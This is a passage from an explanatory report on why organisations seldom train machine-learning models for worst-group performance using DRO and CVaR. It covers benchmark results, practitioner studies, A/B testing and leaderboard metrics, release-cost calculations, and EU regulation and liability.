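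CVaR also had the highest overall score in every Retailrocket test with a single grouping. The results were closer on MovieLens. With overlapping groups, CVaR scored 0.204 overall, group DRO with length groups 0.203, and ERM 0.197. With only length groups, group DRO beat CVaR overall at all three sets of group sizes, by 0.001 to 0.005. The advice to prefer methods without groups therefore rests mainly on the Retailrocket results and the practical difficulty of choosing groups.

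Some of the differences are small enough to be noise. ERM doesn't use groups, yet its overall score on Retailrocket varied from 0.223 to 0.229 between experiments. CVaR's lead is larger than that variation, but group DRO's is no larger in several of the tests with taste groups. The smallest group had 20 users, and ERM's score of 0.013 there means the hidden item ranked in the top 20 for only one of them.

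Tuning may also have helped CVaR. The researchers tried ten values of α, from 10% to 95%, and kept the one with the best overall validation score. They tried five step sizes per grouping for group DRO and streaming DRO, while ERM had no such setting. At about eight hours per run on a graphics processor, the ten CVaR runs on Retailrocket took about 80 hours. At α = 95%, CVaR ignores only the easiest 5% of each batch, so the selected model may not have trained on a very severe worst case.

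Simple weights did worse here than in the image and text experiments. Weighting films by inverse frequency lowered the overall MovieLens score from about 0.197 to 0.121. In a dataset of a million ratings, a film with five ratings gets a weight of about 200,000, 600 times the weight of a film with 3,000 ratings. Taking the logarithm of the weights reduces this ratio to about two, and the log-weighted models scored almost the same as ERM.

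All these results come from stored data, and the study doesn't report a test on Amazon's customers. Such data also records only what people chose from the items they saw. *Debiasing Sequential Recommenders* addresses this problem by building a KL ball around the distribution of items that the system showed, on the assumption that users' true preferences lie near it.

A developer can also apply DRO after a recommender has predicted what people will like. *Distributionally robust optimization for recommendation selection* (2026) uses it to pick a fixed number of items for each user, and reports more varied recommendations at the same accuracy on three public datasets. The calculation takes a few seconds per user, so a million users at three seconds each would take about 35 days on one machine.

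### Speech recognition

Group DRO can fail in speech recognition because losses in different languages aren't comparable. Many recognisers are trained with a loss called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which tends to be higher for longer recordings, even if the transcript has few errors. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) found that group DRO gave a large weight to Spanish, which had many long recordings, although the model already recognised Spanish better than most of the other languages.

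Their method, CTC-DRO, compares languages on batches with about the same total length of audio, roughly 50 seconds. It also changes the weight update to

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\exp\big(\eta L_g/(q_g+s)\big)}{\sum_h q_h\exp\big(\eta L_h/(q_h+s)\big)},$$

where $s$ is a smoothing constant. A group that already has a large weight gains less from the same loss. If three languages have constant losses of 2, 1 and 1, ordinary group DRO eventually gives all the weight to the first. With $s=0.1$, the weights settle at 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225. At $s=1$, the first language again gets everything.

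Bartelds and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two large pretrained speech models on five sets of languages from a public benchmark. The worst language's error rate fell in all five sets, by up to 47.1%, and the average error rate fell by up to 32.9%. These are benchmark results from university researchers, who have released their code and models.

At Google, Kim, Lu and colleagues (2024) used group DRO to train an accent classifier rather than the speech recogniser itself. *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition* describes how they trained it to identify English accents from recordings in which American speakers greatly outnumbered Irish or Scottish ones. With ordinary training, accuracy averaged 72.4% across accents, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points. Sampling equally from each accent gave 73.0% and 11.1 points, and group DRO gave 73.4%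 and 9.8 points, so equal sampling alone achieved most of the reduction in spread.

Kim and colleagues then used an accent classifier to find Indian-accented speech in a large collection of YouTube audio, and fine-tuned a speech recogniser on it. The recogniser got 13.7% of words wrong on Indian-accented test speech, compared with 15.2% after fine-tuning on a random sample of similar size. Results for American speakers were about the same. The improvement came from choosing better data, since they didn't use DRO to train the recogniser itself. They didn't compare the speech they found with what an ordinary classifier would have found, and they don't mention any deployment.

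### Driving, finance and forecasting

Research on self-driving cars often applies the worst case during path planning rather than model training. If several prediction models disagree about where a cyclist will be in two seconds, a cautious planner can choose a path that is safe under all their predictions, without retraining any of them. *Long-Tail Prediction Uncertainty Aware Trajectory Planning for Self-driving Vehicles* (2022) takes a similar approach, using an ensemble whose disagreement shows where training data are scarce. It reports safer plans in those situations and no excessive caution where data are plentiful.

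*Distributionally Robust CVaR-Based Safety Filtering for Motion Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2023) restricts a vehicle to regions where the CVaR of its distance from a collision stays within a limit for every distribution close to the observed one. *DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025) minimises risk over a set of distributions while planning, and reports that only its method produced safe motion in unfamiliar situations without extra training in its experiments. Both are research planners, so they don't show what carmakers do.

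The Basel Committee's market risk rules base banks' capital requirements partly on expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. But a bank can calculate a portfolio's CVaR whatever objective it used to train its models, so these rules are not evidence that banks train models with CVaR.

Forecasting a high percentile can also be mistaken for worst-case training. A shop that wants to run out of a product in at most 5% of weeks can train a model to predict the 95th percentile of demand, by penalising a forecast that is one unit too low 19 times as much as one that is one unit too high. The model targets the tail of demand, but training still minimises the average loss over all products and weeks, so this is ERM with a lopsided loss. The model may still do badly on a particular group of products.

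### Software for training and testing

Developers who want to try DRO no longer have to write the algorithms, though they still have to choose the uncertainty set and its size. In *DRO*, Liu, Wang and colleagues present dro, an open-source Python library with 14 formulations of DRO and nine kinds of underlying model, which combine into 79 methods. It works with scikit-learn and PyTorch, two of the most common machine-learning libraries. They report that on large datasets it runs 10 to more than 1,000 times faster than baseline implementations.

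Fairness toolkits offer related methods under other names. Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, can report any performance measure separately for each group. It can also train a model to minimise average loss while keeping every group's loss below a chosen bound. Training with group DRO amounts to looking for the lowest such bound that any model can meet. IBM's AI Fairness 360 includes a method that reweights combinations of group and label. A developer could therefore use methods very close to those in this field without calling them DRO, which is another reason that counting mentions of the name would underestimate their use.

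Download or popularity figures would not show how common worst-case training is in industry either. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) studied 28 GitHub projects, most of them academic, in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*. They caution that a project's stars and copies on GitHub don't measure industrial adoption. The tools they studied mainly attack or test a model, and some also apply defences such as adversarial training.

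On 21 January 2026, five of the 28 projects were active, 22 had received no changes to their main code for 180 days, and one had been archived. The researchers estimate that half of such projects become inactive within about 41 months and 30% are still active after five years. CleverHans, a library for adversarial testing, had more than 6,400 stars but was inactive. Inactive software may still work, but a company that relies on it may have to keep it compatible with new versions of other libraries. The study doesn't cover DRO libraries such as dro, so it doesn't show how well their developers maintain them.

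### What engineers describe doing

*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 18 engineers responsible for models in use, in fields including chatbots, self-driving cars and finance. The engineers preferred to improve a model by changing its data, for example by finding new input features, rather than its architecture. They put considerable effort into keeping several test sets up to date, particularly so that the sets covered the subpopulations they cared about. They released new models to a gradually growing share of users and retrained models regularly as data changed. After release, they relied on monitoring, on-call staff and elaborate rules that block wrong outputs.

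Shankar and colleagues' main findings concern data, evaluation, release and monitoring, not the training objective. In *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production*, a survey of robustness in deployed systems, Bayram and Ahmed (2024) likewise describe a process that runs from data checks and testing to continuous monitoring and retraining. They also note that robustness depends on the algorithm as well as the data.

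Teams that test models by hand can miss failures they aren't looking for. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) gave a hypothetical computer-vision model to 18 practitioners with at least three years' experience in industry or public organisations, and asked them whether to deploy it or fix it first. Their procedures differed widely, and there was no standard for when a model was ready. Many overlooked problems with the content of the training data and some kinds of failure, such as brittleness. Most didn't know the research on finding and correcting such failures. This suggests that some teams never compare worst-case training with their usual methods, although the study didn't ask about DRO specifically.

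### When the usual substitutes are enough

When a model does poorly on a group because it has seen too few examples, collecting more is usually the best first step, but rare examples are hard to find. If one recording in a thousand has the accent a team needs, finding 500 examples by random sampling means checking about 500,000 recordings. If the team first selects recordings with a rough classifier, and a fifth of those selected have the accent, it needs to check only about 2,500. New data help less if they contain the same misleading pattern the model already relies on. For example, a classifier that recognizes waterbirds by the water behind them needs more photos of waterbirds on land.

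Hard-example mining collects the cases a model gets wrong and adds them to its training data. It resembles CVaR training and JTT, but a person can check each case before adding it. This suits teams with few enough errors to inspect, because they can correct wrong labels instead of training on them. A team with millions of errors can check only a sample.

Class weights give rare labels more influence in training and don't require group labels. They may be enough when the model does badly on a group mainly because its label is rare, as with toxic comments in CivilComments. They can't give different weights to two groups with the same label, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The MovieLens results show that a team should limit extreme weights.

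A team can refuse to release any model whose accuracy on an important group falls below a threshold. This is enough if at least one candidate model passes. If all the candidates rely on the same shortcut, the check will reject them all and the team will still need a better model. The check is also noisy for small groups, and a team that checks 50 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect two or three false alarms per release.

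Releasing a model in stages limits the harm if these checks miss something, provided that the team looks at groups separately. Suppose the new model gets 1% of a million daily queries, and 0.5% of those, or 50 a day, belong to one group. If the group's error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the model makes about five more errors a day, which nobody would notice among some 500 overall. But a team that tracks the group separately and checks whether the answers are right would find about 70 errors in a week instead of 35.

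Rules work well for failures that a team can describe precisely and replace with a safe output. For example, a shop can block alcohol from the recommendations on a child's account, regardless of how the recommender scores it. It's much harder to write a rule for an unusual patient whose scan looks healthy. Rules also accumulate, and the engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed complained about managing years of tangled filters and checks.

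Human fallback passes uncertain cases to a person. It is enough when the model is unsure about the cases it gets wrong and people have the time and skill to do better. A system that refers 2% of 100,000 daily cases sends 2,000 to reviewers. At five minutes each, these take about 167 hours, or a full day's work for 21 people. But a model that has learned a shortcut may be confident when it is wrong. For example, a bird classifier that relies on the background could label a duck on grass a landbird with 99% confidence, so the system wouldn't refer the image for review.

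Monitoring and retraining can correct for a change in the data after it has begun, if the correct labels arrive soon enough. Labels for spam may arrive within hours, but the online retailer that Duan and colleagues describe had to wait a year to learn which of its new customers had left.

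## Why do organisations seldom optimise for the worst case?

Researchers have rarely asked developers why they don't train with DRO, but they have asked many about responsible AI, a wider field that includes fairness, safety, privacy and transparency. The answers suggest several reasons. Managers judge models mostly by averages and leave teams little time for anything else, and many teams use a model that another company trained and have no control over its training.

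### What 161 studies of practitioners found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies. The search covered work published between 2018 and August 2025, and the earliest studies found were from 2019. All the studies gathered evidence from industry workers, mostly through interviews (106 papers), surveys (28) or workshops (26). Only two ran controlled experiments, and only nine included participants from Asia.

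More than 120 of the papers report that companies give responsible AI less priority than other AI development. Practitioners say responsible AI teams are badly understaffed because managers assign engineers to the core model first. These teams have to work within product teams' timelines and budgets, so their checks for bias are often superficial. Leaders often push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

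More than 120 papers also report a lack of expertise, even among people whose job is responsible AI. Some practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits didn't know the difference between in-process methods, which change how a model trains, and post-process methods, which adjust a trained model's outputs. Group DRO is an in-process method, so these practitioners would have had trouble recognising what it offers. Others tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded sex. More than 100 papers describe guidelines and tools as too abstract for real projects. Practitioners in several studies said that fairness toolkits mainly evaluate predictions and give little help with earlier stages, such as exploring the data.

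Deng and colleagues also found improvements. In studies before 2023, many participants had never tested a model for fairness, and others had done so only after a public complaint. More recent studies describe in-house testing procedures, specialised jobs, and daily use of toolkits such as Fairlearn. Some companies now count documentation towards employees' performance targets. However, *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) found that most industry strategies for fairness testing were still ad hoc, and that some teams relied on general measures such as accuracy, precision and recall.

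The review covers responsible AI as a whole rather than DRO specifically, and most of its studies concern predictive models, not generative ones. It also counts papers that mention a problem rather than companies that have it. Applying its findings to DRO is therefore an inference. A team with no time to measure accuracy by group probably won't take the extra time to train for the worst group. The inference is weaker when a team has a commercial reason to use a worst-case method. In the tests by Acharya and colleagues, for example, CVaR improved a recommender's overall score, so a shop with no interest in fairness could still adopt it.

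### Averages in papers and on leaderboards

Engineers learn many of their methods from research papers, and these mostly report averages. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on computer vision and language processing. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 76 reported accuracy or error rate, the most common kind of measure. Most (175) tested on data from the same distribution as the training data, while only 53 used data from a different one (some did both). Few papers reported results by group, and none analysed fairness.

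A team can start by asking whether a model will work well in a particular setting and end up with a single accuracy figure. Evaluators usually ignore the input once the model has made its prediction, so they don't distinguish a missed pedestrian on the pavement from one crossing the road. They then average over everyone the model affects. They also give all errors equal weight, even mistaking a person for an animal. Each simplification removes information that developers need to notice a problem in the tail.

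Averages can still be appropriate in research. Accuracy on similar data helps someone who has invented a learning algorithm find out whether it generalises. Hutchinson and colleagues worry that developers of real applications adopt the same measures, although they need to know how their product will affect its users.

Language-model leaderboards still rely heavily on averages. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of how much rankings depend on a benchmark's choice of tasks, defines a model's score on each benchmark as its mean over the tasks. The official scorer for AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, computes the same average. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) audits comparisons of methods for diagnosing software failures across 778 cases from 11 subsystems. It points out that a single number per method doesn't show where the method has an advantage, although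 a company chooses a method for its own system, not the whole pool.

Some benchmarks now measure more than accuracy. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) cites HELM, which also covers robustness, fairness and toxicity, but adds that overall rankings become less stable as benchmarks include more tasks and measures.

A few failures can dominate a score that emphasises the worst results. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark for AI agents that make code run faster, combines its tasks with a harmonic mean. Each task adds the reciprocal of its speedup score to the denominator, and the benchmark raises any score below 0.001 to 0.001. A complete failure therefore adds 1,000, compared with 1 for a task with a score of 1. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found that the ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the denominator, depending on the submission. An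 agent can then rank below another because of a few near-total failures, even if the two are equally good at everything else. Averages may persist partly because they are easier to interpret.

Leaderboards that rank models by average accuracy also discourage researchers from publishing robust models. Group DRO's average accuracy is usually a few points lower than ERM's, so it would rank below ERM no matter how much it improved accuracy on the worst group.

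### What an A/B test counts

Many companies decide whether to launch a change by running an A/B test, which gives the new version to some users and the old version to others. The test usually compares the average outcome per user, such as clicks or revenue. Every click or euro counts equally, so a customer who spends €1,000 counts as much as 100 customers who spend €10 each. Small groups therefore barely affect the result unless they click or spend a lot. For example, if the success rate rises by 15 percentage points for 2% of users and stays the same for everyone else, the average rises by only 0.3 percentage points.

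A team could look at the 2% of users separately, but the standard error would be about seven times that of the estimate for all users. *Rewarding Noise* (2026) shows why companies have reason to distrust noisy results. Product teams choose what to test, while another team sets the rule for launching. If that rule uses the raw estimate, product teams can benefit from running many imprecise tests, because some will look good by luck. A team that searched dozens of small groups for a large gain would create the same problem.

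The paper considers a correction called posterior-mean scoring, which combines each estimate with what the company expected before the test. Suppose the effects of past changes varied around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a new test has a standard error of 0.2 points for all users and 1.4 points for the small group. A measured gain of 3 points would then count as 2.9 for all users, but only about 1.0 for the small group. The correction is reasonable, but a small group then needs a larger gain or a longer test to influence a launch decision.

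Companies can measure inequality in these tests. At LinkedIn, Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, used the Atkinson index, an inequality measure from economics, to analyse thousands of experiments over more than a year. One common version of the index is 1 minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the ordinary mean, so it is 0 when everyone has the same outcome. The next table applies this version to the monthly hours that ten imaginary users spend on a site.

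| | Each of nine users | Tenth user | Mean | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10 | 1 | 9.10 | 0.127 |
| Change 1 | 10.5 | 1 | 9.55 | 0.131 |
| Change 2 | 10 | 3 | 9.30 | 0.047 |

Change 1 does better in a test of averages, but change 2 reduces inequality by more than half. The index needs no group labels because it compares individuals. It is used to assess product changes, not to train models, but a company that used it would have a reason to consider models that do better for the worst-served users.

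### A release decision

Suppose a company has a model in use and a candidate to replace it. The candidate's average accuracy is 0.5 points lower, but its accuracy is 15 points higher, at 85% instead of 70%, for a group that makes up 2% of users. If each user supplies one case, then in every 10,000 cases:

- the group has 200 cases, and the candidate makes 30 fewer errors on them;
- the candidate makes 50 more errors overall, so it must make 80 more on the other 9,800 cases.

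Let $c_g$ be the cost of an error in the group and $c_o$ the cost of an error for anyone else. The candidate is worth releasing if

$$30\,c_g>80\,c_o,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad c_g>2.67\,c_o.$$

If an error costs €3 for other users, an error in the group would therefore have to cost more than €8. The table shows the net benefit of releasing the candidate under four assumptions.

| Assumption | Cost per error, group | Cost per error, others | Saved in the group | Added elsewhere | Net benefit per 10,000 cases |
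|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors cost the same | €3 | €3 | €90 | €240 | −€150 |
| The company counts lost sales, and the group spends half as much | €1.50 | €3 | €45 | €240 | −€195 |
| Break-even | €8 | €3 | €240 | €240 | €0 |
| Errors do serious harm to people in the group | €20 | €3 | €600 | €240 | €360 |

If the group's users bear the €20 of harm while the company loses only €1.50 in sales, the company has a financial reason to keep the old model, even though the candidate does less harm overall. This conflict of interest exists whichever method was used to train the candidate, including training on balanced data.

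A fixed cost can also prevent the release. If training and checking the candidate costs €50,000 and its net benefit is €360 per 10,000 cases, the company must handle about 1.4 million cases to recover the money. A large online service handles that many in a few days, but a hospital could take many years.

The cost comparison also matters only if someone makes it. Many companies could have a rule that no new model may lower average accuracy, which would reject the candidate whatever the errors cost. With 100,000 users on each version and an average accuracy of around 90%, the 0.5-point fall would be nearly four times its standard error, so the test would probably detect it. The 15-point gain would be more than ten times its standard error, but the team would see it only if they looked at the group separately.

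The candidate would have the higher average accuracy if the group's share rose from 2% to more than about 5.2% and accuracy inside and outside the group stayed the same. A company that plans to expand into the group's market might therefore release the candidate for commercial reasons alone.

### Customers come first

Teams have trouble agreeing on how serious an error is and whose errors to count. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) studied 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The researchers interviewed product managers, then ran workshops in which seven of the teams planned a disaggregated evaluation of their own product.

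One team was building a fraud detector for companies that run money-transfer platforms. The people responsible for detecting fraud wanted a strict model, while those responsible for the business didn't want it to flag almost every client. The team brought the two sides together to agree on a measure of overall performance, but nobody in the discussion represented the people whose transfers the model might wrongly flag. The team's technical manager said that the customer, meaning the platform company, defines the best metric.

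One company often judged features by usage, such as how many suggestions people accepted, but a manager on its text prediction team said that usage was not a measure of success. The team had started to invent measures of output quality and of how catastrophic a failure was. Other teams that created new measures couldn't agree on whether to use them.

All seven teams listed more groups than one evaluation could cover. To choose among them, they considered the severity of the harm, how easily they could collect data or fix the problem, the risk of bad publicity, and the group's commercial value. Each of these criteria can favour a group that already gets good results. Speakers of British English were suggested because their problems would be quick to fix, although Madaio and colleagues doubt that they get especially poor results. Multiplying severity by the number of people affected favours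 large groups. Companies also divided the world into market tiers, and one manager worried that people in a lower-tier market might get a useful feature two years late.

Group DRO would override many of these priorities. It minimises the highest group loss, regardless of the group's size or revenue, so it could give most of the weight to speakers of a language in the lowest market tier. This protects them, but a manager with a revenue target may object. Commercial priorities can also influence which groups the team lists, and group DRO doesn't protect a group that is left out.

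Practitioners also said that leaders wanted evidence of harm before they would pay for an evaluation, but the team needed the evaluation to get that evidence. There was a small sign in the workshops of how little time teams had. Madaio and colleagues encouraged each team to keep planning during the two to six weeks between its two sessions, but none discussed the topics again before the second session. Some did describe other fairness work.

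These teams volunteered for a study of fairness, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most teams. Six of the seven workshop teams worked on language products. The workshops covered only the design of evaluations, so they don't show what a team would do after it found a gap.

### When a company can afford only one training run

Much of the research on practitioners concerns large technology companies. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people from startups, the public sector, companies outside the technology industry and similar organisations. One startup, which trained a model mostly on videos of dogs, found that performance sometimes fell unpredictably when it retrained the model after collecting more data. Large companies often deal with this by training a model several times on the same data and keeping the best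 version, but the startup couldn't afford to. Only one interviewee, from the company most like a large technology firm, described doing so.

DRO is hard to use when a startup can pay for only one training run. Idrissi and colleagues' comparison took 250 runs for each method on each dataset. This startup could try far fewer, but even five would be too many. One run also produces only one model, so the startup can't easily use worst-group accuracy to choose between models. Subsampling would be a better fit because it shortens each run and needs little tuning.

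The startup had difficulty even though it had noticed the groups. It was considering a separate model for each characteristic, such as breed, so that it could add data without disrupting the whole system. Deng and colleagues' review reports a similar pattern: people at small companies recognised the value of testing for bias but had little time for it while their business was struggling to survive.

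Cost doesn't explain every case. A company that uses a linear model with a few thousand records can train it in seconds on a laptop, so it could try hundreds of settings. Its main obstacles are more likely to be a lack of staff time, knowledge and group labels.

### When another company trained the model

Many teams now build products on a general-purpose model they didn't train. If they can only prompt it, they can't change its training objective. They can still test its answers for each group, change the prompts, block some outputs or choose a different supplier. If the supplier allows fine-tuning, they may be able to provide balanced examples, but the supplier may still control the loss function.

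Deng and colleagues describe how this arrangement divides both information and responsibility. The company that trains the model may have no data about its eventual users, and the company that has this data may know little about the model's design. Cobbe and colleagues called the result an "accountability horizon" in 2023, because each company can see only part of the chain. With group DRO, one company may hold the group labels while another runs the training, and contracts or privacy law may prevent the first from sharing the labels.

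The model's supplier also has many customers to satisfy. Suppose one application accounts for 0.1% of its queries, and a badly served group makes up 2% of that application's users. If these users send as many queries as the others, the group accounts for 20 in every million queries the supplier receives. The application's developer has good reason to care about this group, but its poor results would barely change the supplier's average. A worst-case objective would take the group into account only if the supplier treated it as a separate group in training, and there are thousands of possible groups.

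Deng and colleagues say that the studies they reviewed gave supply chains relatively little attention, and that researchers still know little about responsible AI at developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They expect split responsibility to become a more serious problem as companies use more generative AI.

### Or do simpler methods work well enough?

Teams may also have good technical reasons not to use DRO. On most of the benchmarks described earlier, balancing the groups did about as well as DRO, and engineers already protect users with better data, rules and monitoring. A 2019 study cited by Hopkins and Booth found that practitioners at ten major companies were more concerned with collecting varied data than with changing the model. Hopkins and Booth heard the same from smaller organisations. If such measures solve the problem, the rarity of DRO doesn't show that companies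 neglect small groups.

Some teams may also not use DRO because they have never heard of it, rather than because of technical objections or commercial pressure. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (2025) cites research suggesting that most practitioners may not know which fairness methods are available. It adds that those who look for one can find it hard to search and choose among them.

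These explanations lead to different predictions, which a researcher could check inside companies.

| What to check | If incentives are weak | If teams lack knowledge | If simpler methods are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do teams measure accuracy by group? | Rarely, unless a customer or regulator asks | Some do, but don't know how to respond | Usually |
| Do they balance groups or collect data for weak ones? | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually |
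| How large are the gaps in released models? | Often large | Often large | Mostly small |
| What happens when a team gets a DRO model, free and already tuned, with better worst-group accuracy and a slightly lower average? | It keeps the old model | It releases the new one | It releases the new one only if balancing can't match it |

Few of these observations exist. The best evidence for weak incentives is that many teams, at least until recently, didn't test for differences between groups. Without such a test, a team can't know whether its simpler methods have worked. A lack of knowledge could also explain the missing tests, and the two causes can reinforce each other, since a company that gives fairness low priority is unlikely to pay to train its staff in it.

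The technical explanation is stronger for teams that do test. They can balance their data first, and benchmark experiments suggest that DRO will often add little after that, which probably explains why these teams seldom choose it. Weak incentives and ignorance probably explain why many other teams never look for a method to help their worst group. Nobody knows how many teams are in each position.

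Two kinds of evidence would help most. Companies could record every candidate model's average and worst-group accuracy, which model they released, and why. If they often rejected candidates like the one in the release example without estimating the cost of errors, this would point to incentives. Researchers could also follow the teams that have adopted regular fairness testing since 2023. If these teams have closed most of their gaps and still don't use DRO, that would support the technical explanation.

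### What could change the incentives?

Regulation can make a poor result for a small group more expensive. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently on all three. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) notes that a provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

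These requirements do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the amended Act postpones the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

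Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, doesn't prescribe a training objective or set a minimum for worst-group accuracy. It mentions backup systems and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust. Elsewhere, the Act requires technical documentation to state a system's accuracy, both overall and for the specific groups on whom the provider intends it to be used. This comes close to requiring disaggregated evaluation, but a provider could meet it with a model trained by ERM, on balanced data or by group DRO.

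A fine could still change the release decision. By its own count of lost sales, the company in the example would lose €195 per 10,000 cases by releasing the candidate, or €195,000 a year at 10 million cases. If its annual turnover is €1 billion, the maximum fine is €30 million. Releasing the candidate would then pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of that fine by more than 0.65 percentage points. Whether the real chance is anywhere near that high depends on how regulators interpret "appropriate" and how often they investigate.

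Deng and colleagues found that regulation can influence companies before it takes effect, because employees use the prospect of it to argue for funding and staff. They also warn of symbolic compliance, in which a company adds committees and documents without changing its products. For example, a company could document that a model performs much worse for some groups and release it anyway.

Audits could make such gaps harder to ignore. Owotogbe and colleagues selected 74 publications from 2,890 records, derived 43 requirements for any framework for auditing robustness, and asked 128 practitioners to rate each one. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were in agreement or strong agreement. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, about external components and dependence on suppliers, a problem teams also face when another company trains their model.

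An audit of this kind starts from a specific claim, such as that an image classifier will keep a stated minimum accuracy on images with a stated amount of noise. A company could make a similar claim about its worst group. The auditor then decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The requirements apply to the audit and leave the choice of method open, including which loss a developer minimises. Owotogbe and colleagues mention robust optimisation as one training technique among several and treat it separately from the tests of a model's robustness. The practitioners rated how relevant and practical the requirements seemed, but nobody has yet tested whether they work in real audits.

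Buyers can act without waiting for a regulator. If customers define the best metric, as the fraud team's manager said, they can ask for worst-group accuracy. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which work on explaining AI decisions gained support inside companies once customers asked for it. They also cite studies in which leading firms had added responsible-AI criteria to their purchasing. A hospital could require at least 85% accuracy in every group it lists. In the release example, the old model would fail this requirement because its accuracy for the small group is 70%, while the candidate would just meet it.

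The buyer would also need enough test cases. With 200 cases from a group, a model whose true accuracy is exactly 85% would fail the test almost half the time, and one with a true accuracy of 89% would still fail about 3% of the time. A supplier therefore has to aim above the minimum, which may reduce the model's average accuracy further. The supplier could use any method to reach the target, including collecting more data from the group.

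Liability can make a company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on users. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. It makes producers liable for defective products that cause death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, but the Directive doesn't specify how developers should train models. A producer can generally avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, but this would be hard to argue for a gap that a simple breakdown by group would have shown. The Directive does not compensate people for a rejected job or loan application, so pressure in those cases would have to come from discrimination law, the AI Act or buyers.
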